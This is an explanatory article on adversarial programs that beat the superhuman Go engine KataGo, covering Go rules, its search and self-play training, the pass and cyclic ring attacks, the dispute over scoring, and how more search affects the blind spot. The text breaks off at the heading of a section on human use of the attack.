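# Blind spots in superhuman Go programs and what players learned from them

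## How Go is won and how Go programs choose moves

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to control more of it than the other. Computer programs have beaten the best professionals since 2016. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest open-source program, and many players practise against it and use it to analyse their games. In 2022 a research team trained a far weaker program that beat KataGo by luring it into losing a large ring of stones, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Strong amateurs then learned to do the same by hand, and new versions of the attack have defeated several attempts to fix the flaw. The failure concerns whether the opponent can capture a given group of stones, which decides most games of Go.

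### Stones, eyes and territory

KataGo's test matches follow a short set of rules that Tromp and Taylor set out in *The game of Go* (2014). Players place stones on the 361 points where the board's 19 by 19 lines cross, and Black plays first. Stones never move, but captured stones are removed from the board.

Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group (diagonal contact does not count). The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of the board has four, and two stones side by side there have six. A group with one liberty left is in atari. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, however large it is. Joined stones therefore share their liberties and are captured together.

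A move first removes any enemy groups without liberties, then any of the player's own. This order explains why some groups are permanently safe. If Black has surrounded a White group whose only liberty is one empty point inside it, Black can play there because the White group is removed first. If the White group instead has two separate interior points, called eyes, a Black stone on either one has no liberty and captures nothing, since White still has the other, so the Black stone is removed. Black would have to fill both eyes at once to capture the group, so it stays alive even if White passes on every turn. The KataGo project's rule document calls a group "pass-alive" if no series of consecutive enemy moves can capture it.

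A group without two eyes may still connect to a living group or capture some of the stones around it. Often two neighbouring groups shut each other in and neither has room for two eyes. The players then race to capture each other's group, and they judge the race by counting liberties. If each group has four, whoever moves first wins. If one has four and the other five, the group with five wins no matter who starts, so a good player leaves the area alone. Real races are harder to count because the two groups may share liberties or contain an eye. Sometimes neither side can attack without losing its own stones, so both groups survive.

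The ko rule prevents endless repetition. In a ko, Black captures a single stone, and White could immediately capture the stone that took it, restoring the earlier position. White must first play elsewhere, usually making a threat that Black must answer, and can retake afterwards because the board has changed. The superko rule forbids recreating any earlier position in the game.

Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side counts its stones on the board and the empty points that only its stones enclose. White also receives komi, a fixed number of points to make up for moving second. With a komi of 7.5, White wins by half a point if the board splits 184 to 177 in Black's favour. A large capture changes the score by much more than that, since losing thirty stones takes thirty points from one side and normally gives thirty to the other. Human players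 usually agree at the end on which stones are dead and remove them, but a program playing under the strict rules has to capture dead stones or they still count. The Wang team's matches relaxed this requirement slightly by removing enemy stones from inside pass-alive areas.

When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places two or more handicap stones before White's first move.

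### From a position to a move

KataGo chooses a move with a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, and a search that runs the network many times. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the first version, in which the network receives 18 yes-or-no values for each point on the board. These record whether a stone of either colour stands there, whether its group has one, two or three liberties, whether ko forbids a move, where the last five moves fell, and a few tactical facts. Ten further numbers encode the komi and the rules. Groups with four or more liberties get no liberty mark, so their prospects must be computed from the pattern of stones.

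That pattern passes through many layers. Most of them recompute the values at each point from that point and its eight neighbours, so information spreads outward step by step. Wu added layers that feed in averages and maxima from the whole board, because ko fights and other tactics link distant areas. The strongest network at the time of the attack (the "2022 network" from here on) has 40 blocks of such layers and about 47 million adjustable numbers. In August 2026 the project began moving its training to transformers, a design in which each part of the board can use information directly from every other part.

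Two outputs matter for play. The policy network gives every possible move a probability, according to how likely the move is to be good. The value network estimates the chance of winning from the current position. (They are strictly two ends of one network and share most of its layers.)

KataGo could simply play the policy network's favourite move. Normally it searches first, building a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each such step, a playout, starts from the actual position and follows moves down the tree until it arrives at a position the tree does not yet contain. The network evaluates the new position, and the estimate enters the running average of every position on the path that led there. On the way down KataGo takes the move *c* with the highest score under a formula called PUCT:

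$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\, P(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

*V(c)* is the average estimate over all positions examined so far beneath move *c*. *P(c)* is the probability that the policy network gives the move. *N(c)* is the number of playouts that have gone through it, and the sum under the square root counts the playouts of all the candidate moves *c′*. The constant *c*<sub>PUCT</sub>, which Wu set to 1.1, controls the weight of the second term. That term is large for moves that the policy network recommends but the search has explored little, and it shrinks as those moves receive more playouts. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

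Suppose KataGo has made 100 playouts, all on three moves, and *V* is a win rate between 0 and 1. The remaining 0.08 of policy probability is spread thinly across the rest of the board.

| Move | *P* | *N* | *V* | Second term | PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.081 | 0.631 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.52 | 0.165 | 0.685 |
| C | 0.02 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.110 | 0.510 |

The next playout goes to B, although A has the better average, because B has had few playouts for a move with its probability. If the averages stay the same, the search won't try C a second time until it has run more than 300 playouts in total. If C is the winning move, a short search will miss it. A longer search will come back to C, but the new estimates will come from the same value network as the first one. The search uses a true result instead of an estimate only when a line of play reaches the end of the game.

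When the search stops, KataGo essentially plays the move with the most playouts, here A. Search effort is usually measured in visits, the number of positions the program examines before it plays. With one visit, there is no search, and the policy network alone determines the move.

### Learning from games against itself

KataGo learned without human games. Its network began with random play and improved through self-play, in which the same program takes both sides. From each finished game, the value network learns to predict who won, and the policy network learns to predict how the search divided its playouts among the moves. The search usually finds a better move than the policy network's first suggestion, so the policy network improves by imitating the search, and the next search starts from better suggestions.

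Wu's first full run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. A new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 100 of their 200 test games. Volunteers have supplied the computing power since late 2020, and by November 2026 the KataGo training site listed more than 106 million training games.

There is good reason to expect self-play to remove weaknesses, because the opponent is an equally strong copy of the program and has a chance to exploit any flaw in its play. When the copy happens to find the right reply and wins, the value network learns to rate such positions lower, and the policy network learns to give less probability to the moves that lead to them. Wu also mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each full search, with a weight of one quarter, so that training would sometimes try moves the policy network rates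 as unlikely. Wang and colleagues therefore expected self-play to have already found and removed any exploit that was easy to discover.

Game theory partly supports the expectation. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least the result that perfect play guarantees, whatever the opponent does. The strategy's exploitability, the most an opponent could gain against it, is therefore zero. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to such an equilibrium. In one classic form, each player repeatedly computes the best reply to the average of the other's past play.

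KataGo's training only approximates this. Nobody can compute a best reply in Go, which has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so the program uses the improvement that a few hundred or a few thousand visits bring. Its network also trains on a window of recent games, and training against recent versions of oneself can go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always trains to beat its latest version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Some theorists have argued that such cycling matters less in games like Go, where among highly skilled players the stronger one should beat everyone the weaker one beats. But a program also learns little from self-play about positions that neither copy ever plays towards.

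KataGo's developers ran into that limit before anyone attacked the program. Early versions misplayed the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously difficult corner opening sequence, and self-play did not correct the mistakes until the developers started some training games from positions in the sequence. Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained their own Go program without such positions for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The professional Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger against it, took a large early lead and won.

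### The evidence for KataGo's strength

Most of the evidence that KataGo is superhuman comes from comparing it with other programs. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of a DeepMind program, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Wu then played KataGo against ELF in three matches of 400 games each, and KataGo won 239, 246 and 254 games. KataGo's 2022 network had at least thirty times as much training as the one that played those matches.

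Wang and colleagues used these results to estimate Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for every one lost. They assumed that ELF, at the 80,000 visits it used against the professionals, would beat the best human at least 90% of the time. They then used matches between programs to estimate KataGo's rating, and also estimated ratings for smaller amounts of search. Tseng and colleagues later extended the estimates to newer networks.

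| KataGo network | Visits | Estimated Elo | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 (no search) | 2,738 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 | 8 | 3,063 | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023 | 64 | 3,951 | Tseng and colleagues |
| 2022 | 512 | 4,500 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 | 4,096 | about 5,120 | Tseng and colleagues |

The top human was rated 3,845 in 2022, and the highest human rating up to May 2024 was 3,877. So the 2022 network plays like a weak professional without search, and it passes the best humans at around a hundred visits. A home computer with a good graphics card completes that many in moments.

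The assumed 90% win rate is slightly higher than the evidence supports. Winning all twenty games against those four professionals shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is at least 83%. Using 83% instead lowers the Wang team's figures by roughly 120 points, which still leaves the 2022 network at 512 visits hundreds of points above any human.

A more direct test came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in a three-game series in Seoul. Shin had two handicap stones in every game, a head start worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. Before the deciding game, an evaluation put Shin's chance of winning at 99%, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin lost the first game, won the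 second by 4.5 points and, according to 권's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* (2026), won the third by 11.5. Both margins are smaller than the head start. Three games is a small sample, and a player who is ahead protects the lead instead of enlarging it, but the series fits the estimates well.

The Elo figures also rest on the assumption that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. The KataGo project tries to avoid what it calls "rock-paper-scissors" on its site by rating each new network against a variety of others, but these are all KataGo networks too.

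## Training a program to find another program's mistakes

Matches between strong programs cannot reveal an opponent that plays badly in general but still beats one of them. Wang and colleagues set out to train such an opponent. The idea came from a position that one of them, Michael Dennis, devised for KataGo, and their paper shows a hand-made example. Black has several separate columns of stones and wins by connecting them. If White plays into a gap between two columns, Black closes that gap. If White plays elsewhere, Black closes one of the gaps. The connected columns then surround a large White group, which Black can capture. People solve this easily, but when KataGo played both sides, it lost 40% of the games as Black, probably because Black must answer correctly throughout a long series of moves.

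An opponent in a real game has to reach such a position one legal move at a time, against a program that is trying to win. The team therefore trained a program, the adversary, to find its own way of beating another program, the victim.

### Earlier attacks on self-play programs

Four of the team had tried this on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked control programs that other researchers had trained through self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. The adversary won 86% of the time without standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner responded with movements that made the runner lose. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversary in 99% of games but lost more often to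 the ordinary blocker. A blocker that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of games, so unusual behavior alone did not defeat the runner.

The adversaries had trained for less than 3% as long as their victims. Further training against an adversary protected the victim from that adversary, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that worked. But these robots were far worse at their games than people are, so the results did not show whether strong self-play programs had similar weaknesses.

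In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used game theory to estimate how much the best possible opponent could gain against a given strategy. Computing the best reply exactly is infeasible in Go, but a program can learn a good reply to a strategy that stays fixed, and its gain is a lower limit on what the best opponent could achieve. In two small games where the exact answer is known, the learned replies achieved between 86% and nearly 100% of the possible gain. The researchers then attacked a copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo follows. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90% of Go games against the copy without search and 65% against it with 800 visits. They estimate that at 800 visits the copy played somewhere between the level of a top-300 human and slightly above the best human.

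Timbers and colleagues also noted that exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. A chess program that loses only to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. The amount of training it takes to find the exploit therefore matters too.

A third group, Lan and colleagues, attacked KataGo in 2022 by altering its input. According to Wang and colleagues, adding two chosen moves to the record of recent play made KataGo play bad moves at up to 50 visits, even though the additions hardly changed who was winning. Wang's team objected that an attacker who can dictate the opponent's moves has easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

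### What the attacker may do

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the adversary can only place a stone or pass, like a normal player. The victim stays the same throughout the attack. Away from the board, the attacker may feed any position into the victim's neural network and see its move probabilities and win estimate, but may not read the adjustable numbers inside the network. KataGo's numbers are public, so the team imposed this limit on itself. It matches the situation of anyone who can run a copy of a commercial program without seeing how it works inside.

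The team judged an attack by its win rate and by how much computation its training took. If they had used win rate alone, a stronger version of KataGo produced by longer training would count as an attack. They also wanted the adversary to beat the victim but lose to some ordinary player that the victim beats. This would show that the adversary exploits a particular weakness and is not just better at Go.

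The team replaced self-play with victim-play, in which the adversary trains on games against the fixed victim. The adversary learns only from positions where it is its turn to move, because the aim is to exploit the victim's moves, not imitate them.

The adversary is built like a small KataGo, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40 in the 2022 network, and it takes about a fiftieth as much computation to evaluate a position. Its network starts from random numbers because the rules of the attack forbid copying the victim's network. The team also thought a random start would steer training toward finding weaknesses instead of producing a stronger ordinary player.

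### Searching with the victim's own network

Normal search would hide many of the victim's mistakes from the adversary. KataGo assumes during its search that the opponent chooses moves much as KataGo itself would, and it looks increasingly at the replies that are best for the opponent. Suppose the adversary is considering a move *x* to which the victim has two plausible replies. One refutes the move and wins for the victim, and the other is a blunder that loses. As a normal search continues, it concentrates on the refutation, and the estimated value of *x* falls towards

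$$\min_r V(x,r)$$

where *V(x, r)* is the adversary's chance of winning after the victim's reply *r*. The adversary would give up on the move, even if the real victim blunders nearly every time.

Wang and colleagues changed what happens at the victim's turns. In the simpler version of their search, the sampling variant, the program asks the victim's policy network for its move probabilities and draws a reply at random according to them. The value of *x* then approaches

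$$\sum_r P_{\text{victim}}(r \mid x)\,V(x,r)$$

If the victim's network gives the blunder a probability of 0.9 and the refutation 0.1, the first calculation values *x* at 0 and the second at 0.9. On its own turns, the adversary still uses the PUCT formula with its own policy and value networks. The averages always include finished games, but they leave out the value network's estimates for positions where the victim is to move, which that network never trains on.

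Sampling predicts a victim's moves very well when the victim plays without search, but it underestimates a victim that searches, because search finds some refutations that the policy network misses. A more exact form of the sampling variant averages the network's output over rotated and mirrored copies of the board, as KataGo does, and takes up to eight times the computation.

The recursive variant corrects this by running the victim's whole search each time the adversary's search reaches one of the victim's turns. This makes the prediction as accurate as the randomness in the victim's play allows, but it takes much more computation. With sampling, an adversary with 200 visits needs 200 network evaluations per move. With the recursive variant, against a victim with 64 visits, about half of the adversary's visits require 64 evaluations each, for a total of 6,500. The team therefore trained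 its main adversaries with sampling and used the recursive variant mostly in tests, to see how much a better prediction would help.

Recursive search helped even when its prediction of the victim's moves was rough. An adversary from a later stage of the project lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits per move, and in five of those losses it had reached a winning position. In such cases the sampling search sometimes predicts that the victim won't defend, so the adversary delays the capture and loses the chance when the victim does defend. When the researchers reran the five positions with recursive search, the adversary found the winning move in three of them by simulating no more than 100 of the victim's million visits, and in all five by simulating 100,000.

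### Starting with weaker victims

A network with random numbers loses almost every game to a professional-level opponent, and it learns little from a long series of identical results. KataGo's training method reduces this problem because the network also learns to predict details such as who will own each point on the board, which it can do from lost games. The team added a curriculum, a sequence of victims of increasing strength. The KataGo project has published networks from its whole training history, so the adversary could start against an old one and move to a newer one when it was winning often enough. The team could also make the victim stronger by giving it more visits.

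The first adversary trained against six KataGo networks in turn, from older to newer, all playing without search. The first network came from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the last was the 2022 network. The adversary moved on to the next network whenever it won more than half its games. As it adapted to the last network, its win rate against the first fell from over 90% to about 22%, so it had evidently learned how a particular opponent played.

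### Winning by getting the victim to pass

The finished adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 network playing without search. Wang and colleagues estimate that training it would have taken about 20 days on one V100, a graphics processor common in data centres. Training the 2022 network would have taken at least 15,881 days on the same processor, so the adversary needed about 0.13% as much computation.

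An invented but typical board shows how these bizarre-looking wins come about. The adversary plays Black and has built an L-shaped wall of 21 stones that closes off 100 empty points in the lower right corner. On the other 240 points of the board, White has 46 stones, with 26 Black stones scattered among them. Those 26 stones have no prospect of making two eyes, and White could easily capture them. Instead White passes, Black passes too, and the game ends.

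Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the 26 scattered stones still count, but neither side gets the 168 empty points outside the corner because that area touches both colours. With a komi of 7.5, the score is very different from what it would have been if White had played on.

| | Both players pass now | White first captures the 26 stones |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 47 stones + 100 empty points = 147 | 121 |
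| White | 46 stones + 7.5 = 53.5 | 240 + 7.5 = 247.5 |
| Result | Black wins by 93.5 | White wins by 126.5 |

KataGo's high estimate of its chances is badly wrong for the game it is playing. The estimate is right in a way, since capturing most of the stones would be simple, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project website of FAR AI, a research organisation where several of the team worked. In 250 games that Wang and colleagues sampled, the 2022 network passed and lost 247 times and won the three games in which it did not pass. After its last stone, its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. It predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the same results almost perfectly, so the positions are not inherently hard for a neural network to evaluate. The researchers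 attribute KataGo's error to how different these positions look from those that arise in self-play.

Crude versions of the trick work less well. A script that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games when the 2022 network had Black and used no search, mostly because of komi. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. One of the researchers, a beginner at Go, studied the adversary's games and tried to copy its play. This failed against KataGo with the settings used in the experiments, and worked only against a KataGo bot on a public server that had an option switched on to make it pass more readily. The same beginner easily beat the adversary, which gave the team the circular result it was looking for, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the beginner and the beginner beats the adversary.

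The attack failed once the network under attack used a little search. Against the 2022 network with eight visits, the adversary's win rate was 15% with sampling and 88% with recursive search. At 16 visits the recursive variant won 8%, and at 32 visits neither variant worked. Giving the adversary more visits did not help.

### The dispute over the scoring

The first version of the paper, in 2022, reported only the pass attack. Many of the Go players who commented in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, thought the result had little to do with Go. Two people who finished a game in the position described above would agree that the 26 scattered stones were dead, and White would win by more than a hundred points. On this view, KataGo had correctly evaluated the game as decided and lost because of a scoring method designed for the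 convenience of computers. One commenter credited KataGo with behaving as its human users would want.

Some critics went further and accused the team of testing KataGo under rules it had not trained on. Wu's original paper does say that self-play used modified Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a player need not capture enemy stones inside pass-alive territory. But this exception applies only if the surrounding stones are pass-alive, and in the published games they were not. A member of the team replied that KataGo would not have won under any area-scoring rules it had ever supported, and that it receives the rules as part of its input. One critic looked up the definition and withdrew the accusation. The team had also switched off the option that makes KataGo pass early for the benefit of human opponents.

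The remaining disagreement was about what a network should be able to recognize without search. The author argued that KataGo's network is trained to imitate its search, which detects the danger as soon as it considers what happens if both players pass. The network had therefore been trained to avoid this failure, yet still made it. A commenter answered that such positions may be so rare in self-play that the network had hardly any chance to learn about them, and that devoting more of its capacity to them could make it weaker elsewhere. The two arguments are compatible, and the second is close to the paper's own explanation, but the author and the commenter disagreed about whether the weakness matters.

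The pass attack did not work against KataGo as people normally use it. Wu reportedly said on a chat server that he could not get KataGo to pass wrongly when it used even a tiny amount of search. Wang and colleagues later repeated their tests with settings closer to those of real matches and found that the attack stopped working beyond a few visits, far below what players normally use. The attack is good evidence that self-play can leave a serious error in a network and that a search for an opponent can find it with little compute. But it is poor evidence that KataGo misjudges which groups live and die, because the program correctly evaluated the scattered stones as weak.

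Another criticism, quoted in the discussion from Twitter, was that textbooks already explain why simple self-play can leave a program exploitable. The authors replied that most of the machine-learning experts they had asked expected the attack to fail. One author conceded on LessWrong that the adversary won through a technicality, but said the team was already working on attacks that did not need one.

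### Forbidding the early pass

To remove the technicality, Wang and colleagues added a rule, which they called the pass-alive defence, to the victim's program. After each search, the program rules out passing unless it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. It also may not play inside that territory, because it could fill its own eyes. On the board described earlier, White would have to keep playing and would eventually capture the scattered Black stones.

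The pass attack then lost all 1,000 games against the 2022 network playing without search, and all 1,600 in a separate test. Nothing else about the victim had changed, so the adversary's earlier wins must have depended on the premature pass.

In an early test, the defence lengthened games against the adversary from an average of 95 moves to 421, twice the length of a typical professional game, because the victim had to keep playing long after the result was clear. The defended network also won about 46% of 2,000 games against the undefended one, a loss of roughly 30 Elo points. The authors call the two roughly equal in strength, which is fair for this purpose.

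The team then trained another adversary against the defended network, this time starting from an early KataGo network instead of random numbers, and it exploited the defence itself. It repeatedly created a seki, a standoff that neither side can attack without losing stones. The right move in a finished game with a seki is to pass, but the defence prevented the network from passing. In one example, the undefended network passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the defended one plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. This adversary lost to the undefended network. A later attack would therefore show a weakness in KataGo itself only if it also worked with the defence switched off.

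The team then restarted the search for an attack from a random start, with the defence on throughout. The new curriculum had 28 stages. It went through eleven KataGo networks without search, from a very early, small one to the 2022 one, then kept the 2022 network and roughly doubled its visits at each stage, from 2 to 131,072. To move on, the adversary had to win half its games in the early stages and three quarters once the victim was searching. The whole run used less than 2% as many games as KataGo's training but 14% as much computing, because each of the victim's moves took so much computing towards the end. It produced an adversary that won by capturing a large ring of stones and beat the 2022 network with or without the defence.

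## The cyclic attack, move by move

This second search produced the cyclic adversary, a program that follows a plan a person can see on the board. Kellin Pelrine, an expert-level amateur (6 dan) on the team, analysed one of its games in detail, and Wang and colleagues published the analysis with results from several thousand other games. All these results concern the 2022 network. Later KataGo networks have trained on such positions and respond differently.

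### One game in stages

In Pelrine's game, the 2022 network plays Black with the pass-alive defence switched on. It uses 1,600 visits per move, far more than it needs to outplay the best humans. White is a slightly earlier version of the adversary, using 600 visits.

White opens badly, and by move 9 Black's win estimate is above 90%. Pelrine thought a strong human would have a large advantage from the same position. White puts most of its stones on the second and third lines from the edge, so the centre becomes Black's. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps White later, because a player who is strong in an area can safely ignore several moves there.

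At move 20 White starts a small group in one quarter of the board. It becomes a square four, a group whose only eye space is a two-by-two block of empty points. The group is dead by ordinary standards, because if White plays on one of the four points to divide the space, Black takes the middle one of the remaining three, leaving White at most one eye.

Black surrounds this group with stones that connect into a ring. Dead stones stay on the board until someone captures them, and capturing a square four takes several moves because White can take the first stones that Black plays inside. Black has no obvious reason to make those moves. But every inner White stone that touches the ring takes away one of the ring's liberties. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a thread on a Go server's forum, one player described the adversary as feeding KataGo dead groups that use up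 its liberties from within.

The inner group can also be alive. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), a LessWrong post that explains the attack to outsiders, recommends giving it just enough room for two eyes, so that Black can never remove it.

From move 74, White starts to use its dead stones and surround the ring from outside. This takes more than 100 moves, and Black has many chances to break out. According to the LessWrong post, KataGo typically plays elsewhere during this stage, often making small, slack moves, as programs do when they are far ahead.

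Black's last chance to save the ring comes at move 189, when one move would rescue it and Black would still win by a huge margin. Pelrine called such rescues trivial for any human of the network's usual strength, and thought that someone who had played for only a few months might find them. Black plays a different move, and the ring can no longer be saved. White wins by 83.5 points after another 109 moves, according to *Game analysis*, a page of the project's website.

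The adversary builds these rings very reliably. Pelrine also looked at ten games the adversary lost, and in every one it had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. It builds rings, and wins, only on boards of at least 12 by 12 lines. It has little other skill. When the team let the public play against it on the Go server KGS for a month, it settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank, after more than 2,300 games.

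### Counting the ring's liberties

The following position is invented and much simpler than the one at move 189, but Black faces the same choice. X is Black, O is White, and dots are empty points. The White stones outside the ring connect to a living White group beyond the diagram, and the three Black stones on the right belong to a living Black group.

```
. O O O O O O O . .
O O . O . O . O O .
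O X X X X X X X O .
O X O O O O O X O X
O X O . O . O X A X
O X O O O O O X O X
O X X X X X X X O .
O O O O O O O O O .
```

The ring has 20 stones, no eyes and four liberties: the three gaps above it and the point A. The White group inside has two eyes, so Black cannot capture it.

If Black plays at A, the ring connects to the living stones on the right and is safe. If White plays there first, the ring has three liberties left, and Black can't escape through any of them. Playing a Black stone in one of these gaps would only remove one of the ring's own liberties. White fills the gaps one at a time and captures all 20 stones with the third move. Black gets three turns before then, but no move saves the ring.

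White's move at A therefore decides the game before any Black stone is captured. A player can see this only by checking where each liberty leads. If the group inside were dead instead of alive, Black could also escape by capturing it before White fills the outside liberties. Black usually loses this race by starting too late.

In a game from an earlier stage of the adversary's training, Black's main group has only two liberties left. Black should give up some stones at the bottom to secure the group. Instead, Black connects those stones to it, which fills one of the two liberties and puts the whole right side of the board in atari. Black has further chances to escape while the players exchange a few moves on the left, but White then captures everything on the right.

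### The win estimate during the attack

Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture.

A high win estimate for Black is defensible until Black's last chance to save the ring, since Black would win with correct play. After that, the estimate is wrong. According to FAR AI, the victim remains confident of victory even many moves after the loss has become irreversible. In 25 games that the adversary won at a low level of search, the team counted an average of 6.4 moves between the last chance and the quickest possible capture.

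The team also measured the error over whole games with cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for confident mistakes. If a program gives itself a probability *p* of winning and then loses, the penalty is

$$-\ln(1-p)$$

The penalty is 0.69 for an estimate of 50%, 4.6 for 99%, and 6.9 for 99.9%. In the games the adversary won against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, the network's penalty was well above its self-play level for most of the game. It came close to that level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. The adversary's estimates were less extreme and changed much more slowly.

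In some games the estimate swings wildly. *Game analysis* follows one in which the 2022 network has White and 4,096 visits per move:

| Move | White's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

Black captured the ring at move 273 and went on to win by 140.5 points. The swings happened during a ko fight, in which the stones each side can capture change from turn to turn, so some of the movement may reflect real changes on the board. But anyone watching only the estimate would have seen White recover from near-certain defeat twice in 24 moves.

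### Win rates and cost

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of the following matches.

| 2022 network | Visits | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the pass-alive defence | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| With the pass-alive defence | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Without it | 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| Without it | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Without it | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
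| Without it | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The adversary does at least as well with the defence off, so it is not exploiting the defence. The team also checked that it was not winning by getting KataGo to pass.

The last two rows rest on only 50 games each. The true win rates could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91% at a million visits and from 58% to 84% at ten million, so the drop between them may be chance. The drop from 97.3% at 4,096 visits is too large to be chance. The ten-million-visit search also ran 1,024 threads in parallel, which tends to weaken play at a given number of visits. Still, ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer and are 125 times as many as ELF OpenGo used against the professionals.

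The adversary gives up most of the board to build its trap, so its games are rarely close. Among the sample games at 4,096 visits on the project website's *Cyclic attack* page, it wins eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and loses two by 155.5 and 231.5. Near the end of one win, it had captured 56 stones, worth about 112 points, while KataGo had captured three.

Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single V100, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Much less would have been enough to show the weakness. An earlier version trained with 4.7% of KataGo's computation won 64.6% of its games against the defended network at 4,096 visits, and a version trained with 7.6% won 94%. The rest of the training consisted mainly of games against victims that used more search.

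*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that the adversary won more than 95% of games against a victim without search after 200 million training steps. It took another 300 million steps to beat the network reliably at 4,096 visits. After that, the adversary adapted to stronger search with little additional data.

### What more search changes

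The adversary's games from different stages of training show how it got past the search. At around 220 million steps, it was already luring the network into building a large group with few liberties, though the group was often not a ring. It surrounded the group with ko fights and single stones in atari. Until just before the capture, Black could usually save the group or the important part of it. This worked when the network played without search but won almost no games at 4,096 visits, because searching even a few moves ahead reveals the coming capture.

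From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly built rings. Near 500 million, it began to produce positions in which Black made the decisive mistake at least three moves before the capture, and it won more often against opponents that used search. Pelrine noticed that one of KataGo's earliest and weakest networks resisted the middle version of the attack better than stronger networks did. When far ahead, the weak network played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

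For the same reason, a win by the victim does not prove that its search detected the danger. Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but did not. In the other six, the victim broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group, but those moves were also natural ways to finish a game it was winning easily. More search might also lead KataGo to build fewer rings without making it better at judging them.

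To test KataGo's judgement directly, Pelrine took ten games it had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still win. He chose positions with clearly right and wrong moves. The team then let KataGo search each position for longer and checked whether it ranked a winning move first. The team did the same with six positions in which the capture was only three moves away.

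| Visits | Correct in the ten positions | Correct in the six three-move traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

More search clearly helps, and 500,000 visits is feasible in a serious game. But KataGo still fell for one of the three-move traps at a million visits and solved it only at 2.5 million, although an average human player can read three moves ahead.

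The search is so inefficient here because it relies on the value network, which keeps rating the ring as safe until the capture is imminent or complete. If each turn offers ten plausible moves, there are 100 million sequences of eight moves. The policy network steers KataGo toward some of these sequences, but it is unlikely to suggest rescuing a group that appears safe. When nearly every move appears to win, their ratings are similar and the search spreads its visits among them. A player in the Go server thread gave KataGo 10,000 visits in a position from one of the adversary's games, with the analysis setting that widens the search turned off, and every possible move still received at least 50.

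The victim also has to detect the capture further in advance against the fully trained adversary. In 25 of this adversary's wins against a victim using ten million visits, the quickest capture came on average 8.4 moves after the victim's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 in the low-search games. The difference is statistically significant, but the low-search games used an older version of the adversary, so it reflects that version's play as well as the victim's search.

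Finally, the team took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move. Each was the last position in its game where KataGo could still have won. The team gave it a billion visits to find the right move, about a hundred times as many as programs typically use in tournaments against each other, and KataGo still chose a losing move in all five positions.

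## Humans using the attack, and other programs that fall to it

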